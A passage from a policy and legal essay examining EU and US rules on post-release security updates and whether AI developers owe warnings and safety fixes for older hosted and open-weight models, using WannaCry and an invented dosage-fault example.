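The developer has no such view of the open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that once people download the weights, the developer has no central point from which to watch how they use or adapt them. It can look for clues, such as misuse of similar hosted models or faults in public versions fine-tuned by others. In the example, 80 of the 110 dangerous answers that remain each day come from private copies without the add-on, and the developer would not know that number. Some of those copies run under other names, so their users may never realize that the warning applies to the product they use.

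The dosage fault is also a fairly favourable case, because nobody running the model wants it to recommend an overdose, so its operators would install the add-on if they knew about it and it didn't make the model worse in other ways. If the fault instead made the model willing to help with cyberattacks, the people most likely to exploit it could run their own copies and would want to leave it unfixed.

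## What the law requires after a product or model has been released

From December 2027, EU law will require companies that sell software or connected devices to fix security flaws for free, usually for at least five years. In the United States, a seller may have to warn people about a danger it discovers after the sale, but it rarely has to repair anything. For AI models, the rules in both places mostly concern documents, risk assessments and incident reports.

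| Law | Applies from | What it requires after release |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer directives on digital content and goods | 1 January 2022 | Sellers supply updates for as long as a consumer can reasonably expect them |
| UK connected-device rules | 29 April 2024 | Makers publish how long they will supply security updates |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of the largest AI models report serious incidents |
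| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Makers report flaws that attackers are using |
| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Makers pay for harm, including some harm from missing updates |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with faster reporting |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models from before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Developers document their models, and do more for the riskiest |
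| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Makers fix flaws throughout a support period |

### The Cyber Resilience Act's five-year rule

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to another device or a network. The manufacturer must set a support period for each product, fix security flaws without delay during that period, and normally supply the fixes free of charge. The period must match how long people are likely to use the product, given its purpose and what users can reasonably expect. It must be at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time.

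Five years is therefore a minimum, and a product that people normally keep for twelve years needs about twelve years of fixes. The law firm DLA Piper read the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 the same way. The draft also suggested that each version of a program should have its own support period. The final guidance was published on 27 July 2026 and is not binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 17 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026).

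Manufacturers may also consider how long their competitors support similar products. Companies in the same industry could therefore justify short support periods by citing each other's, but the Commission can set a longer minimum for a type of product if evidence shows that its support periods are inadequate.

A manufacturer can stop fixing an old version of a program early if its users can move to the newest version for free and without paying to change their hardware or software. If the Act had applied to Windows 10, Microsoft could not have used this exception for people whose PCs can't run Windows 11.

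The Act also requires companies to tell users when support ends. The seller must show the month and year of the end date at the time of purchase, and the product must display a notice when that date arrives, if technically feasible. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later, so someone who reinstalls an old program during that time can still get its earlier patches.

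After the support period ends, a company can still charge for patches, so Microsoft could keep selling Extended Security Updates. But it couldn't start charging while people could still reasonably be expected to be using the product. A company that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The rules have large gaps. They exclude medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so they set no support period for a hospital scanner. They also exclude free software that nobody supplies commercially. PHP's four years of support would probably be too short for a commercial product under the five-year rule, but a volunteer project doesn't have to meet it.

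The largest gap in the support rules is for older products. The rules don't cover a product that reached the EU market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it on or after that date. Ordinary security patches don't usually count as substantial, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the final guidance. That is sensible, because a company might otherwise avoid patching an old product to keep it outside the Act. A patch can count if it changes what the product is for or adds risks that the maker hadn't foreseen, for example by opening a new connection to the internet.

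### Reporting attacks on unsupported products

The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and apply to products already on the market, whatever their age. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance confirms that the reporting duties continue after support ends, although the duty to fix flaws does not.

A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must act on this timetable, set out in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency:

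- **Within 24 hours:** send an early warning.
- **Within 72 hours:** give general information and a first assessment.
- **Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available:** send a final report.

The reports go through a single online platform to the national security teams of the countries where the product is available. The platform was live by 14 September, according to Markovic (2026) in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The same article of the Act requires the manufacturer to tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. If the manufacturer doesn't tell them in time, a national team can.

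This makes the duty to warn a legal one for flaws under attack. For instance, if Adobe now learns that attackers are using a flaw in an unsupported version of ColdFusion, it will have to tell the people who run that version. The duty starts only when the manufacturer learns of an attack, so a company that knows an old version has a dangerous flaw, but knows of no attack on it, does not have to report the flaw. Companies also do not have to report attacks they already knew about before 11 September.

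Open-source stewards, organisations that support free software without selling it, must report to the extent that they are involved in developing that software. They can't be fined for breaking the Act.

The Act's nearest equivalent to an emergency patch order is a set of powers over dangerous products. A national authority can tell a manufacturer to remove a serious security risk, or to withdraw or recall the product, even if the product complies with the Act. The Commission can also intervene in exceptional cases. The Act gives the example of a widely sold product with flaws that attackers are using and the manufacturer won't patch. But that product also breaks the Act's rules, so it is unclear whether the Commission could intervene in the same way over a product whose support had properly ended.

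### Consumer rules in the EU and the UK

Two EU directives from 2019, one on digital content and one on goods, already require a business that sells a program or device to a consumer to make sure the consumer gets the security updates needed to keep it in working order. For a subscription, this duty normally lasts as long as the contract. For a single purchase, it lasts as long as the consumer can reasonably expect, given the product's type and purpose.

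Euroconsumers relied on the digital content directive when it complained about the end of Windows 10. Its argument is plausible for someone who bought a PC in 2023, since few people expect a new computer to lose its security updates after two years. But the directives give no number of years, and the claim is against the business that sold the product. Someone who bought a PC with Windows already installed would usually have to complain to the shop, which would have to get a patch from Microsoft. The remedies, such as a partial refund, go to the buyer, so other people harmed by the unpatched PC get nothing under these rules.

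The UK took a simpler approach. Since 29 April 2024, makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet or a home network have had to publish the minimum time for which they will supply security updates, with an end date. That time can be very short, because the law sets no minimum length. Buyers can compare the dates before they choose, and a maker that breaks its promise can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Laptops and desktop PCs are exempt, so the rule wouldn't have covered Windows 10 computers.

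### When a missing update counts as a defect

In addition to the support rules above, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, sets out who must pay when a product injures someone. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still covers older ones. The new directive originally said "after 9 December", so neither would have covered a product that went on sale that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Each member state must write the new rules into its own law by 9 December 2026.

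The new directive explicitly counts software as a product. Its introduction, which Lexaris reproduces, adds that this applies whether the software is on the user's device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A company that runs a hosted chatbot can therefore be liable for a defect in it, even though the Cyber Resilience Act generally excludes software used only through a browser.

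A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect was within its control and comes from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, either itself or through another company, and the definition doesn't mention a support period.

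A vendor that gave a finished patch for an unsupported product only to paying customers, as Microsoft did with XP, would find it hard to argue that the update was out of its control. It would have a better argument that people were not entitled to expect the patch. A product is defective only if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and a court must consider how the maker presented it. A buyer who saw "security updates until January 2033" on the box may not be entitled to expect one in March 2033, though a neighbour who never saw the box might be entitled to expect more. Courts will have to settle this, and their answer will determine how much the directive changes for software whose support has ended.

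The missing-update rule matters most when a product was safe enough at first and became unsafe later, for instance because someone found a way to break its encryption. It matters less for ordinary programming mistakes. The mistake behind WannaCry, for example, was already in XP's code when each copy was sold, so even without the rule, a maker couldn't have used the defence that the defect came later.

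The new directive also changes another defence, and this change matters more for programming mistakes. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That time now includes the whole period in which the product is within the manufacturer's control. A company that learns of a flaw ten years after the sale, and can still send out a fix, can't rely on what people knew when it sold the product. Member states may remove this defence for certain products.

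A licence can't exclude or limit this liability. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred, a court will presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The Cyber Resilience Act is such a rule. According to one of its recitals, quoted in Prighter's *Recital 31*, a manufacturer may be liable if a lack of security updates makes its product unsafe and this causes damage.

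The directive still leaves out most of the harm that WannaCry caused. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use for work. Someone who lost family photos to ransomware could claim, but a company that lost a week's sales or a hospital that had to cancel clinics could not.

A manufacturer owes the same compensation even if a hacker contributed to the harm, but it may owe less if the victim was also at fault, for example by ignoring a free patch. Claims normally lapse ten years after the product reached the market. If these rules had applied in May 2017, they could have helped someone whose copy of Windows XP went on sale in early 2008, but not someone whose copy dated from 2005.

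### Warnings, recalls and careless fixes in the United States

American product liability law varies from state to state. Many courts consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It isn't law until a court adopts it, and not every state accepts its two sections on sellers' duties after a sale.

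Section 10 makes a seller liable if it fails to give a warning after the sale that a reasonable seller would have given. A reasonable seller would warn people if:

1. it knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property;
2. it can identify the people to warn, and they probably don't know about the risk;
3. it can reach them with a warning that they can act on;
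4. the risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them.

Software vendors meet the third condition more easily than most sellers because many of their products can show users a message. The second condition is harder to meet for a vendor that has lost contact with its users, and it also raises the question of how specific a warning must be. Microsoft had told XP users for years that unpatched machines were dangerous, so it could argue that they knew of the risk. An XP user could reply that this general warning didn't tell them which feature to switch off.

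Section 11, on recalls, requires much less of sellers. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it failed to act reasonably in carrying out a recall that the government had ordered under a specific law or that the seller had started voluntarily. The Restatement's drafters feared that a wider duty would make safety improvements ruinously expensive, because a company could have to recall all its earlier models each time it released a better one.

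Whether a software patch is a kind of recall is unsettled. If it is, a vendor has no general duty under this section to patch an old product. But the drafters' reasoning fits software less well than cars, because a carmaker has to bring every vehicle into a garage, while a software vendor can send one patch to a million machines. A court might therefore expect more of a software vendor, particularly one that had already made the patch.

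A vendor that chooses to help must do so with reasonable care. Suppose a company announces that it has patched an old system, and a hospital relies on this to install the patch and reconnect a scanner it had kept offline. If the company never tested the patch on the scanner's version of the system and the flaw is still there, the hospital is less safe than it was before the announcement. The rule on voluntary recalls may apply, and so may an older rule that someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable if they do it carelessly and either increase the danger or lead people to rely on them.

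This gives vendors a small reason not to release emergency patches, since a company that releases no patch can't be sued over a faulty one. That doesn't seem to have stopped Microsoft, which released four emergency patches for Windows XP. A vendor can lower its legal risk further by saying plainly what it has and hasn't tested.

### Why WannaCry's victims had little chance in court

Windows users accept a licence before using the software, and software licences typically disclaim most promises about quality and limit damages to roughly the price of the software. Roberts reported a legal expert's view that companies like Microsoft rely on these contracts to avoid responsibility for flaws. Under such terms, a business that lost $100,000 to WannaCry might have recovered only the price of a copy of Windows.

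The victim might try to avoid the contract by suing for negligence, but under the economic loss rule, American courts generally refuse to award tort damages for purely financial losses. The rule has exceptions, but broadly someone must have been hurt, or property other than the product itself must have been damaged. The idea is that businesses can deal with financial risks in their contracts, and that one mistake could otherwise lead to claims from an almost unlimited number of people. WannaCry's victims mostly lost working time, sales and access to files, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

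Patients were in a different position because they had never accepted Microsoft's licence. But to sue, they needed a physical injury, and NHS organisations reported none. They would also have had to show that Microsoft owed them a duty and that its mistake had caused the injury, despite the roles of the criminals who wrote the worm and the hospitals that hadn't installed the patch.

Some people in the software industry think these obstacles are useful. According to Roberts, they fear that greater liability would make software like medicines, which can each cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Granick added that courts and juries would be no better than computer scientists at working out how to secure software. These are fair arguments against making vendors pay for every flaw, but they are weaker against a duty to warn users about a flaw the vendor already understands.

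### Older models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but Article 111(3) gives developers until 2 August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. The changes the Commission proposed in November 2025 would not move that deadline.

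OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days too late for the extra time. Meta's older Llama models qualify for it. GPT-4 also qualified, but OpenAI has already shut it down. A developer can avoid the compliance work for an old hosted model by retiring it before the deadline. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because people can keep using copies of it, although the Act doesn't explain what a developer owes for a model it no longer offers.

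Most of the duties are about information. Developers must keep technical documents about the model, tell companies that build on it what they need to know, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

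According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 don't require developers to retrain an old model or make it "unlearn" data if that is impossible, if information about the training data is unavailable, or if finding it would be a disproportionate burden. Developers must use their copyright policy and training summary to disclose and justify any such gap. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) similarly describes the concession as covering work that isn't feasible.

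The concession is mainly about training data, judging by the two places for explaining the gaps, and shouldn't be read as permission to leave an old model unsafe. A developer that can't establish which books it used in 2022 doesn't have to retrain the model. But if the model poses a systemic risk, the developer will still have to assess and reduce that risk from August 2027. It could reduce the risk by adding a filter or withdrawing the model.

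Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and later training by the same developer continues that life rather than creating a new model. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes the guidelines as requiring documents to stay up to date throughout the model's "entire lifecycle". When another company fine-tunes the model, it takes on the developer's duties only if the change is large, which the guidelines put at roughly a third of the computing used for the original. Even then, Mayer Brown explains, the duties cover only the change. Most fine-tuning uses far less computing than that, so most companies that adapt an old model have no duties under these rules.

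Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, promise to keep each model's documents for ten years after its release. For models with systemic risk, they also promise to keep watching for dangers after release and to report serious incidents, within ten days if someone has died. They must update their safety report on a model when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold.

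New models get the most scrutiny. The Code calls for a new safety report at least every six months only for a company's most capable models, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. An old model is reviewed again when something goes wrong or new evidence appears. Meta refused to sign the Code, so only the Act itself applies to its Llama models, which include some of the most popular old open-weight models.

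The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. If it finds serious evidence of a systemic risk, it can ask a developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power is the nearest thing in EU law to an order to make a safety fix to an AI model. It would work well for a hosted model but couldn't bring back downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

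### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only "frontier" models, which took more than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold excludes most old models and is ten times the one above which the EU presumes a systemic risk. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, by outside estimates. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but well below the state one.

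For the models they do cover, both laws focus on the time of release. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one, but it needn't publish another for a model it leaves alone. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and review it every year, but the framework describes how the company handles severe risks in general and needn't promise fixes for any particular model.

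Incident reporting is the only duty that clearly applies to a frontier model after its last update, because it doesn't depend on the model's age. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York. These incidents are extreme, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or harm from a "catastrophic" risk, which California defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Neither state's law requires a developer to repair an old model, and neither would usually cover a fault that harms one user at a time.

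### A fire caused by an unsupported heating controller

Suppose a company sells an internet-connected heating controller in France in January 2028, with security updates until January 2033. In March 2033, attackers use an unpatched flaw to override the controller's temperature limit. A heater catches fire and damages the owner's flat and the one next door.

The Cyber Resilience Act required the company to support the controller for as long as people were likely to use it. If people normally keep one for twelve years, five years of support was too short, and the company can be fined. If five years was reasonable, the Act did not require the company to patch the flaw. Either way, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks. It must also tell affected owners what they can do, such as disconnecting the controller from the internet.

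Both the owner and the neighbour can claim compensation for their damaged homes under the Product Liability Directive. If the support period was unlawfully short, the court will presume that the controller was defective. If the period was lawful, the company will argue that nobody could expect updates after January 2033, and the claimants will reply that the company could still have sent one. The neighbour has the better claim, because the owner may have ignored a notice that support had ended. Both claims would lapse in January 2038. With a proper twelve-year support period, the company would therefore have to keep supplying patches for two years after its liability under the directive ended.

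If an identical controller was sold in 2025, the company must still report the attacks and warn its users. But the Cyber Resilience Act sets no support period for that controller, and the 1985 directive has no provision on missing updates.

In an American state that follows the Restatement, the company probably had to warn owners if it knew of the flaw before the fire. It has their email addresses from the app that runs the controller, and a message costs almost nothing. It didn't have to patch the flaw, but a careless patch that switched off the heating in midwinter could have made it liable for the burst pipes. The licence doesn't bind the neighbour, and the economic loss rule doesn't block either claim over the fire, because the fire damaged property other than the controller.

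### A dangerous dose from an old open-weight model

The other case uses the dosage fault from the earlier example. A developer publishes an open-weight model in December 2024 and stops updating it in 2026. In February 2027, a small Spanish company launches a paid health app that runs on a fine-tuned copy of the model. The developer publishes a warning and an add-on fix in March, but the company doesn't install the fix. In April, the app recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and a user is hospitalised.

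The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't help, because its main duties haven't started and a wrong dose isn't a security flaw. The AI Act gives the developer until August 2027 to comply, and even then the developer of an ordinary free model would only have to provide a copyright policy and a training summary. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to a model of this size or to a single injury. The app may count as a medical device, but the separate safety rules for medical devices would apply to the company that made the app.

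The patient's best claim is against that company under the Product Liability Directive, which applies because the app reached the market after 9 December 2026. The company is responsible for a defective component that it chose to build into the app. It could have installed the add-on, so the missing fix was within its control. But it is small and may not be able to pay.

A claim against the developer is much weaker. Its model dates from 2024, so the 1985 directive probably applies, and that directive doesn't mention software. Under the new directive, the developer could argue that it had supplied a fix and couldn't make anyone install it. It might also claim the exemption for free software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a large company that gives away a model to attract customers would struggle to qualify.

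If the developer had known about the fault and told nobody, an American patient might have a reasonable claim under section 10. The developer couldn't identify every person who ran the model, but it could have put a notice on the download page, where companies building on the model would probably look. The patient would first have to persuade the court that the model was a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead over the design of its app, but not over the ideas in its chatbots' replies. A court could treat a wrong dose as either one. If the patient had downloaded the model and run it at home, the only company to sue would be the developer, which had given the model away two years earlier.

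## Do AI developers owe safety fixes for old models still in use?

A patient harmed by an old model's advice may have only a weak legal claim against its developer, but the developer could still have a moral duty to fix the model. For software, the argument for such a duty had four premises: the vendor created the flaw, only the vendor can easily fix it, the flaw may harm people who never chose the product, and a fix costs little compared with the harm. Some of these premises are stronger for AI models than they were for Windows XP and some are much weaker, depending mostly on who has the model's weights.

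### Who caused the fault

A Microsoft programmer wrote the flawed code that WannaCry exploited, whereas a model's tendency to recommend overdoses comes from training on a huge amount of text, and the developer may be unable to explain it. That makes it harder to call the developer careless. But a duty to repair doesn't depend on carelessness, and the developer did choose the training data, test the model and decide that it was good enough to release.

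Responsibility is less clear once someone else has trained the model further. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, warns that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless and widely used. A company that downloads a fairly safe model can therefore introduce a dangerous fault by accident. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models also tend to pass between many parties, often in several countries, which makes it harder to work out who is accountable.

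Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can often show where a fault came from. If both models recommend an overdose in 2% of their answers to the same questions about medicines, the fine-tuned model probably inherited the fault. If the original does so in 2% of answers and the fine-tuned model in 8%, the fine-tuning probably caused most of it. Anyone can run this test on an open-weight model of any age, but outsiders can run it on a hosted model only until it is shut down.

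The original developer has some responsibility even for the extra 6%. Researchers have known since 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can undo safety training, so a developer that publishes weights for others to adapt can foresee this. It should at least tell them to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning.

### Who can repair it

Only the developer, or a cloud company that holds a copy, can change the weights of a hosted model. Customers can only filter its answers or rewrite their own instructions to it. Windows is more open to outside repair because 0patch has a copy of the program to work on, whereas a hosted model leaves nothing on the customer's computer to study.

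Open-weight models are more like PHP, which outsiders can fix. Anyone with the skill and hardware can retrain an open-weight model or make an add-on fix for it. But *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for models whose developers publish everything, points out that rebuilding a model with a different mix of training data requires the data and the training recipe, and many developers publish neither.

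This limit matters most for dangerous knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, removing hazardous material before training is one of the most durable defences, because models that never saw it are much harder to retrain for harm than models patched later. But a developer can't do this for an old model without building a new one. So although outsiders can often fix shallow faults in an open-weight model, neither they nor the developer can readily fix deep ones such as dangerous knowledge.

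### Who gets hurt

The WannaCry worm spread from each infected computer to others, but errors in an AI model don't spread this way. If one copy recommends an overdose, other copies are no more likely to do the same, so the harm grows only in proportion to use. In this respect, the case for fixing a model is weaker than the case for fixing a flaw that a worm can exploit.

But one person with one capable model can harm many others. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Dangerous versions can also spread, because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. Unlike WannaCry, which spread automatically, these versions reach only people who choose to download them.

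The danger of misuse probably shrinks as a model ages. If an open-weight model only offers abilities that people can easily get elsewhere, releasing it adds little risk, and so does leaving it unfixed. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack in December 2026 has much better options than a model from 2024. This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents, because a patient using a health app gets whichever model the company chose, and a wrong dose from an old model is as dangerous as one from a new model.

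### What a fix costs

Changing an instruction takes almost no work, while new weights require a full round of training and tests. The work also depends on how many old versions are still running. In October 2026, OpenAI shut down a group of about a dozen models, not counting customers' fine-tuned versions. A filter that reads only the text going in and out could cover most of them at once, while each would have to be retrained and tested separately. It is therefore usually practical for a developer to filter its old models, even if retraining them would be a poor use of its engineers' time.

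Applied to the original developer, the four duties come out as follows.

| Case | Warn | Release a fix it has already made | Make a new fix | Keep supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model before shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes for a serious fault, or shut the model down early | Until shutdown |
| Dedicated capacity sold after shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes for a serious fault, or end the contract | For as long as it sells the capacity |
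| Superseded open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Only if it promised to |
| Someone else's fine-tuned version of an open-weight model | Yes, if the original has the fault | Yes, if the original has the fault | Rarely | No |

### A hosted model before shutdown

A developer might reply that retiring an old model is itself the safety fix. OpenAI comes close to saying this when it explains that it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. Retirement removes the fault completely, needs no engineering and doesn't depend on anyone installing anything. Microsoft could never withdraw Windows XP from its customers' computers in this way.

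Retiring a model doesn't protect users until it is shut down. In the earlier invented example, a hosted model gave users 200 dangerous answers about doses every day. If the developer had only waited six months for the shutdown, users would have received about 36,000 such answers. The instruction and filter in that example would have reduced the total to about 4,600.

The developer could also shut the model down earlier than planned. That stops the dangerous answers at once, but it breaks every program whose owner hasn't switched to another model yet, and most owners seem to switch late. An early shutdown makes sense when the fault is severe and no filter catches it reliably. If a filter can catch the fault, using it does less damage than shutting the model down early.

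A developer that finds a serious fault in an old model still in use must warn its customers and either fix the fault or withdraw the model early, even if the model is due to be retired soon. It has this duty because it is able to repair the model. Customers can't change the weights, but the developer can get a fix to nearly all of them within days. Some customers will object that they paid for behaviour that stays the same. The developer should therefore tell them about the change in advance and prefer a filter to retraining, but their objection doesn't justify continuing to give their users dangerous answers.

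Retiring a model removes a fault only from the service that retires it. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, retired an early version of its Command R model from its own service in September 2025, but Amazon's cloud service kept offering it until August 2026, as Abraham and Bucknall found. If a developer lets a cloud company keep offering a model for another 11 months, the developer should send that company the safety fix as well.

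### Dedicated capacity sold after shutdown

Like OpenAI's customers, users of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, can sometimes keep using a retired model. Requests to a retired model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

The developer can reasonably argue that it owes these customers nothing more. They are businesses that knew the model was retired and asked for it anyway, probably because they didn't want it to change. Susan Bradley argued much the same about Windows XP.

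The customer is already paying in this case, so the developer can add the price of safety fixes to the contract. This answers the usual objection to continuing support, which is its cost. The contract also has an end date, so the commitment can't last forever. There is some precedent for charging separately for old models. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on a programming blog, explains that some older models on Bedrock go through a period of extended access before their final shutdown, at a price the provider sets. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that price was $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

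Cost is therefore the deciding factor in this case, and it counts against the developer. A company that sells continued use of a model should keep fixing serious faults in it for as long as it charges for that use, and it also knows exactly whom to warn.

The customer should have some say over which fixes it gets. If a bank uses an old model only to sort its own archive, and its staff check the results, the bank can reasonably refuse a fix that would change those results. But if the same model answers questions from the public, the developer should insist on the fix or end the contract, because the people at risk never agreed to that risk.

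### A superseded open-weight model

People disagree most about open-weight models, because a developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to fix every copy. Some argue that a developer is not responsible for a model it no longer controls. Licences often reflect this view. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its older Gemma models, make users "solely responsible" for the models' output and how they use it. Under the terms, Google may update the models but does not promise to.

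A licence settles whether Google or the person who accepts it carries the risk, but not what Google ought to do. The moral argument behind the licence is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. So no developer can have a duty to recall every copy of a model or make sure that everyone installs a fix. But a developer can still publish a warning and a corrected version, so losing control of the copies excuses it from much less than the licence suggests.

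The opposite view is that a developer who knowingly gives up control takes on more responsibility. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that developers lose their means of control over every downloaded copy of a model. It concludes that they shouldn't publish the weights of the most capable models, though it would keep open release for less capable ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) draws the milder conclusion that, because release can't be reversed, everything a developer does beforehand matters more.

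*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues that developers must build accountability into the release itself, but questions whether licences can provide it. It cites reports that people had used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

This view is right that developers can foresee the problem, and a developer who knowingly gives up the means of repair can't later treat the loss as bad luck. But it mostly supports duties before release, such as more testing or a gradual launch. Z.AI took this approach with its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Careful work beforehand can reduce the need for later fixes, but that leaves open how many years of fixes a developer owes if a fault gets through anyway.

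A duty to maintain models for years could also discourage developers from releasing them openly. A university group that publishes a model for a language few companies serve may have no money to maintain it a year later, and if publishing required years of repairs, the group might not release the model at all. People would then lose the benefits of open weights, such as keeping private data on their own computers by running the model there, or checking a developer's claims independently. This is a strong objection to a duty to keep supporting open-weight models, and a fairly strong one to a duty to make new fixes. It barely applies to a duty to warn, because any group that can publish a model can also publish a short description of its flaws.

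Another objection is that the people who would misuse a model will decline the fix. The usual reply is that most users don't misuse the model, which is almost certainly true but doesn't always answer the objection. Suppose 1,000 organisations and individuals run an old model, and two of them use it to attack other people's computers. If the other 998 install a fix that makes the model refuse to help with attacks, the number of attacks stays the same.

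The reply works much better for accidents. In the dosage example, the add-on cut dangerous answers by almost half, because nobody running the model wanted them. The reply also works when the person misusing the model isn't the one running it. For example, a shop might run an open-weight model as a customer-service assistant, and an outsider might try to trick it into revealing other customers' addresses. The shop controls the model and would want the fix. Companies that build on open-weight models inherit weaknesses of this kind, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

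A fix may do a little good even when the operator is deliberately misusing the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that even an easily removed filter deters unsophisticated misusers and gives other companies a starting point for their own safeguards.

The developer of a superseded open-weight model should therefore warn people about a serious fault and publish any fix it already has, including one written for the model's successor that also works on the old version. It rarely has to make a new fix, because other people can fix most of the faults that are readily fixable. The exception is a serious accidental fault that only the developer can fix, perhaps because the repair depends on unpublished training data. A large company that still benefits from the model's popularity should make that fix or publish what others need to make it.

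Some developers will say that users can get the safety fix by switching to the old model's successor. That is a good answer if the new model is free, runs on the same hardware and does the same job. *Project Greenhouse* warns that people can't count on this, because the next version may have a stricter licence or may not be open at all.

### Someone else's fine-tuned version

The Spanish health app in the earlier example ran on a fine-tuned copy of another company's model. Many people would say that the company running the app should be solely responsible for safety fixes. It knows that patients are asking about medicines, it can see complaints, it can install a filter, and it earns the money. The original developer may never have heard of the app.

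The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives this view some support. It describes the sites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main points of control after release. But the developer may still be to blame even if others are better able to act. The framework treats as unsettled the question of who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself, so it had some reason to answer in developers' favour.

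What the developer owes in this case depends on whether it caused the fault. If the original model recommends overdoses as often as the app does, the developer caused the fault and owes the app's maker a warning and any fix it already has. The developer doesn't owe a tested fix for every version that other people have made, so the app's maker has to test the fix on its own version.

If the fault appears only after fine-tuning, the company that did the fine-tuning has the responsibilities a developer would normally have. It should warn its customers and publish any fix it has made. If it runs the model as a service, it should repair a serious fault or withdraw the model. The original developer owes only a general warning that fine-tuning can weaken safety training.

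Making the operator responsible has two limits. A small company may not know which model its product came from, so it may not realize that a warning about the original applies to its product. And someone who runs a fine-tuned model at home is both the operator and the person at risk, with no company to handle safety fixes for them.

When a customer fine-tuned one of OpenAI's hosted models, OpenAI kept the fine-tuned version on its own servers. The customer chose the extra training data, but only OpenAI can change the weights or see how the model behaves for all its users. If a fault comes from the original model, OpenAI owes the same as for any other hosted model. If it comes from the customer's data, OpenAI can reasonably ask the customer to correct it, and should switch that version off if the customer refuses and other people are in danger.

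### Notices on the download page

The easiest proposal to carry out is to tell people on a model's download page when its support has ended. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, already lets developers do part of this in a few minutes. A developer can add one line to an old model's page, and the site displays a banner linking to the newer version, according to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*.

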